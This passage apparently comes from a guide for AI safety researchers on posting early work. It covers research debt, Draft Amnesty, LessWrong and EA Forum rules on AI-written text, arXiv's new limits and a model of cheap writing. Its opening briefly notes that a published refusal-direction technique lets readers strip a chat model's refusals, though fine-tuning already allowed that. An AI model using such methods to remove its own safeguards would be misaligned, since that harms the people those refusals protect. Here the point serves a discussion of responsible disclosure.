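Secrecy has drawbacks too. Other safety researchers can't use a result they never see or find mistakes in it, and an author working alone may misjudge how dangerous it is. The danger of publishing depends largely on what people can already do. Publishing the refusal-direction paper probably added little danger, even though it gave readers an easy way to strip a chat model of its refusals, because, as Nanda points out, people could already do that easily by fine-tuning (training the model a little further). When the danger is harder to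 judge, the author can show the draft to a few trusted colleagues first, which leaves open the option of publishing later.

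## Does early posting clutter the forums, and what do their rules require?

A result that is correct and safe to share can still waste readers' time if the write-up is rough. An author who posts a rough draft saves a few hours, but every reader then has to work out what the author meant. A rough post can also push a better one down the front page.

### Research debt

In *Research Debt*, Olah and Carter (2017) compared poor explanations to the shortcuts programmers take to get software running quickly. The shortcuts save the programmer time but create extra work for whoever maintains the code later. Research debt is the explaining that authors leave for their readers to do. As it piles up, people find it harder to build on each other's work and retreat into narrower specialisms.

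Olah and Carter thought it natural for young ideas to go through a stage of research debt, much like an engineer's early prototypes, but objected to researchers stopping there. People use the idea to argue against rough posts, but an author who posts a rough note in June and a clear version in September has removed most of the debt.

The argument is that an author explains an idea once, but each reader has to understand it separately, so small savings of time add up. Olah's average blog post had over 100,000 readers, so saving each of them one second would save almost 30 hours in total.

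Most AI safety posts surely have far fewer readers. Suppose ten hours of editing would save each reader five minutes. The editing pays for itself at:

600 minutes ÷ 5 minutes per reader = 120 readers

The work is worth doing for 200 readers, because it saves them almost 17 hours in total, but for 30 readers it saves only two and a half hours, and the author should have spent the time on something else.

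Authors rarely know in advance how many readers a post will get. Suppose someone writes ten posts, and nine get 30 readers each while one gets 500. Editing all ten before posting would take the author 100 hours and save readers about 64 hours. If the author posts all ten rough and then edits only the popular one, the editing takes ten hours and saves readers nearly 17 hours if 200 of them arrive after the edit.

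That last condition may be hard to meet. LessWrong's front page favours recent posts, so a post probably gets most of its readers in the first few days. If 450 of the 500 have already read it, the edit saves the other 50 about four hours in total, too little to justify it. Smaller edits are easier to justify. An hour spent on the summary is worthwhile if it saves 60 readers a minute each.

The sum also leaves out people the first version misled. They have little reason to read the second, and one of them might spend weeks on a project based on a misunderstanding. The sum doesn't count readers who gave up early either, who lost little time but missed the result.

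### Draft Amnesty

In 2022 the EA Forum's staff proposed a day for users to post their unfinished drafts. People often told the staff that posting there was intimidating. Drafts sat in Google Drive for months, and sometimes another user made the same point first.

Almost immediately, one commenter objected that the proposal would lower quality and increase volume, when the Forum needed the opposite. A supporter replied that a list of bullet points full of typos can contain an important idea, and cited an off-the-cuff post that was still one of the best references on its subject. A sceptic accepted that such posts exist but doubted that the average unpolished draft would be one.

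Another commenter argued that research debt is mainly a problem for people who feel they have to read everything. On this view, the Forum should get better at separating good posts from bad ones without discouraging people from writing.

The staff went ahead, and the event has run roughly once a year since. According to *Draft Amnesty* (2026), the organiser's announcement for the week of 23 February 2026, authors tag their posts "Draft Amnesty", and readers can filter out the tag. Posts can be skeletal, but readers have to be able to follow them. For example, an author may skip a section and explain that they did so because the background reading was unpleasant, but a placeholder such as "Insert moral knowledge stuff" isn't much use.

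The organiser once used the event to post a piece that was already very polished after months of work, and would not have posted it otherwise. Some authors evidently need permission to post more than they need time to edit.

The tag reduces clutter only for people who use the filter, since everyone else sees the drafts by default. One commenter in 2022 also guessed that readers would stop noticing the difference between drafts and normal posts, and that the event could therefore succeed only by lowering standards. The staff presumably disagree, since they have kept running it, but that doesn't show whether readers gained or lost time.

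### Labels, karma and early feedback

Authors can label a rough post at any time of year with an epistemic status, a note at the top saying how confident they are and how much work they did. The fellow with the lie-detecting probe might write "one model, 50 test questions, duplicates removed by hand, nobody outside the project has checked this". The note takes a minute to write and lets busy readers stop there if they want to. But people may still read too much into a striking number, as Sharkey thought they did with the interim report's 100,000 features.

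A short-form note also limits the harm, because fewer strangers see it. Karma and front-page selection sort full posts, but karma only works after somebody has read them. LessWrong's moderators used to approve weak posts from new users and let readers vote them down. In *[New] Rejected Content Section*, which announced a change of approach in 2023, the team explained that many people would see a bad post before it sank, and that it could still turn up in search results. The *Draft Amnesty* organiser warns that good posts for small audiences don't always get much karma, and a careful result about one probe could easily be such a post.

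Authors can get feedback on a draft without adding clutter to the forum. LessWrong has offered authors with at least 100 karma a button that sends a draft to a member of its team. A first-time author has no karma, so they would need to ask a mentor or a friend. Some people now ask a large language model (LLM). A commenter on *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong* had asked one what an alignment researcher might think of a draft, and reported that the post was much better "and remains unpublished".

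### Polished text without the work

Clean prose used to be some sign that someone had spent time on a post, but AI models can now produce it with almost no effort from the author. In Singh (2025), Paul Ginsparg, who built arXiv in 1991, calls large language models "an existential threat to the entire enterprise". The EA Forum's moderators have seen many posts that look worth reading but contain only a couple of bullet points' worth of ideas. A reader might now waste less time on the fellow's rough page of bullet points than on a polished essay.

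In *I spent $715 trying to claim the Pangram bounty*, Ruby (2026), who works on LessWrong, measured how common AI text has become in submissions to the site. For each year, Ruby ran samples of 80 posts by new users and 80 by established users through Pangram, the commercial detector LessWrong relies on. Pangram flagged 74% of the new users' posts from 2026, up from 16% in 2024. For established users, the figure rose from 3% to 6%.

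Some new users had protested that they hadn't used AI, so Ruby also tested 1,226 passages that people posted before 2020, chosen because they seemed likely to be misclassified as AI text. Pangram flagged none of them. This is good evidence that it rarely flags older human writing, but weaker evidence about people who write today and have picked up habits from chatbots.

### The forums' rules on AI text

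LessWrong's 2025 policy banned first-time writers from using any AI-written text in their submissions. Established users could use AI help if they spent at least a minute on every 50 words and could vouch for the result. *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)* replaced these rules in 2026. Authors must now put AI text in a marked block that names the model. This includes text that a model wrote and a person edited, and text that a person wrote and a model substantially rewrote. Light AI editing needs no label, nor does AI help with research if the words are the author's own.

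The software now automatically rejects posts that score above a threshold on the AI-text detector, even if they come from established users. The quality standard for new users hasn't changed, so moderators are unlikely to approve a first post that consists mostly of blocks of AI text.

The moderators reason that readers want to know what the author thinks. If a reader asks why the author is so confident about a claim, learning that a model added the sentence doesn't help. This matters a good deal for early posts, because an author who posts early to get comments has to be able to answer them.

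Nanda objected in the comments. He often dictates a rough draft, has Google's Gemini tidy it up using samples of his earlier writing, and then edits the result. He thought the policy would have required him to label several of his widely read posts as AI text, and said he would have broken the rule or published elsewhere. A moderator replied that lightly tidying a dictated transcript was fine, and another pointed out that the posts he linked had scored zero on the detector. So a fellow who finds typing slow can still dictate a draft, but should check that the model hasn't added any claims.

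The EA Forum is more permissive. It used to ask authors to disclose AI writing, but people who had barely used AI wrote needless disclosures, while some who posted low-effort AI writing claimed to have edited it substantially. Since 3 July 2026 the Forum has run Pangram on new posts and labelled them "Partly AI-written", "Mostly AI-written" or "~Entirely AI Written". Posts below a certain score get no label. Authors can see the label on a draft and can dispute it, and readers decide whether to keep reading. During Draft Amnesty, the organiser expected readers to downvote posts that sounded like ChatGPT, but was less likely than usual to take a low-quality draft off the front page.

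### arXiv's new limits

arXiv has tightened its rules several times in a year. The peer-review requirement for computer science review articles and position papers, which argue for a view, dates from 31 October 2025. The news site 404 Media quoted arXiv as saying that it received hundreds of review articles a month and that language models had made them easy to produce. Lin, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Stop DDoS Attacking the Research Community with AI-Generated Survey Papers*, likened the flood to a cyberattack that overwhelms a website with traffic.

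Fellows can still post a preprint about an experiment before review. An argument that the field is neglecting some risk is probably a position paper, which they will have to post on a forum or hold until a venue accepts it.

Since 21 January 2026, first-time submitters have also needed an endorsement from an established arXiv author in their own field (Library Learning Space, 2026). Before that, a university email address was enough. A MATS fellow may be able to get an endorsement from a mentor, but an independent researcher may have to ask a stranger.

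arXiv also suspends authors for a year if a paper contains clear proof that they didn't check a model's output. CERN Courier (2026) gives the examples of citations to papers that don't exist and a leftover instruction to fill in the real numbers. After the year is up, as 404 Media reported, arXiv restricts what those authors can submit. Checking the references is therefore one piece of polish that can't wait until after posting.

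arXiv's latest rule change, a limit on submissions, took effect on 1 October 2026. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, Boboris (2026) announced it as a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation. arXiv had received 40,363 papers in September, up from 20,569 in September 2024. According to Avasthi (2026), the limit is two submissions per calendar month and three active at once, and rejected papers count towards the total. Avasthi objects that moderators' spare time now determines how much science gets recorded. The cap will hardly affect a fellow with one paper, but a careless submission now uses up half the month's allowance.

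It is harder to tell how fast the number of AI safety papers is growing. One newcomer to the field used Claude to search for them, compiled a database of nearly 4,000 published since 2020, and judged most of them insubstantial. The search missed most blog posts, and a single total doesn't give the rate of growth.

### Kuhle's model of cheap writing

The economist Wolfgang Kuhle has modelled what happens when writing gets cheaper faster than reading does. In the model in Kuhle (2026), in *AI-Augmented Research*, each author has a reputation, which is the probability that a paper of theirs is correct. A reader can ignore a paper, trust it, or pay a cost to check it. Checking is better than ignoring when:

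reputation ≥ cost of checking / value of a correct result

It is better than trusting when:

reputation ≤ 1 − cost of checking / damage from a wrong result

Suppose a correct result is worth 1, a wrong one does damage of 2, and checking takes effort worth 0.2. Readers then ignore authors with reputations below 20%, trust those above 90%, and check everyone in between. If the effort rises to 0.5, they check only authors between 50% and 75%. At about 0.67, they check nobody, believe authors above 67%, and ignore the rest.

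Easier writing makes clutter worse because more papers compete for the same amount of attention. Readers skip papers by newcomers and don't check those by well-known authors. This reverses only if AI reduces the effort of checking faster than the effort of writing.

Kuhle then supposes that readers give up and ask an AI to summarise what the papers conclude about a yes-or-no question. Papers that copy an AI's answer all share its mistakes. When the AI is wrong, careful papers have to outvote them, which they can do only while the AI-written share stays below:

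1 − 1 / (2 × accuracy of careful papers)

If careful papers are right 80% of the time, the limit is 37.5%. If an AI also referees the papers and accepts only half of those that disagree with it, the limit drops to about 17%, because the AI rejects some papers that could have corrected it. A server for unreviewed preprints restores the limit to 37.5%, but above that level no rule about which papers to accept will help. Kuhle thinks arXiv's October 2025 rule brings back the filtering that such a server would otherwise avoid.

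This argument is theoretical, with no data, and it assumes that mistakes in careful papers are independent. That seems optimistic for AI safety, where many people read the same forums and learn from the same mentors. The model also treats every paper as equally hard to check, but an author can make checking easier by posting the code and explaining where the test questions came from. That may be an unknown author's best way to get a careful reading.

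### Posting early with no track record

A moderator has to approve a first-time poster's submission to LessWrong, so for them posting early means submitting early. The site shows rejected submissions on a public page, usually with a reason. Ruby's 74% counts only what Pangram flagged, so it isn't the full rejection rate, as moderators also turn down posts that people wrote themselves. It still suggests that a large share of first submissions now fail on AI text alone.

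The team's standard reasons for rejection include introductory-level writing about AI, ignoring earlier discussion of the topic, and an opening that doesn't make the point clear, so new authors need to do some work on clarity before submitting. But the team also advises them to start with something short, so that they don't write thousands of words before learning of a serious problem. It described a rejection as quick feedback from a moderator that hurts less than downvotes from a crowd, though moderators may now have less time to explain rejections because they receive so much AI-generated text.

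In *LW Team is adjusting moderation policy*, a moderator suggested opening with about three sentences that make the audience and main point clear and, if possible, give the best piece of evidence. The fellow could write: "This is for people who build lie detectors for language models. My probe seemed to be 94% accurate, but three-quarters of its test questions were reworded copies of its training data. On the 50 new questions it scored 76%." A page of bullet points could follow. Someone who isn't sure the idea merits even a short post can ask first in LessWrong's monthly open thread.
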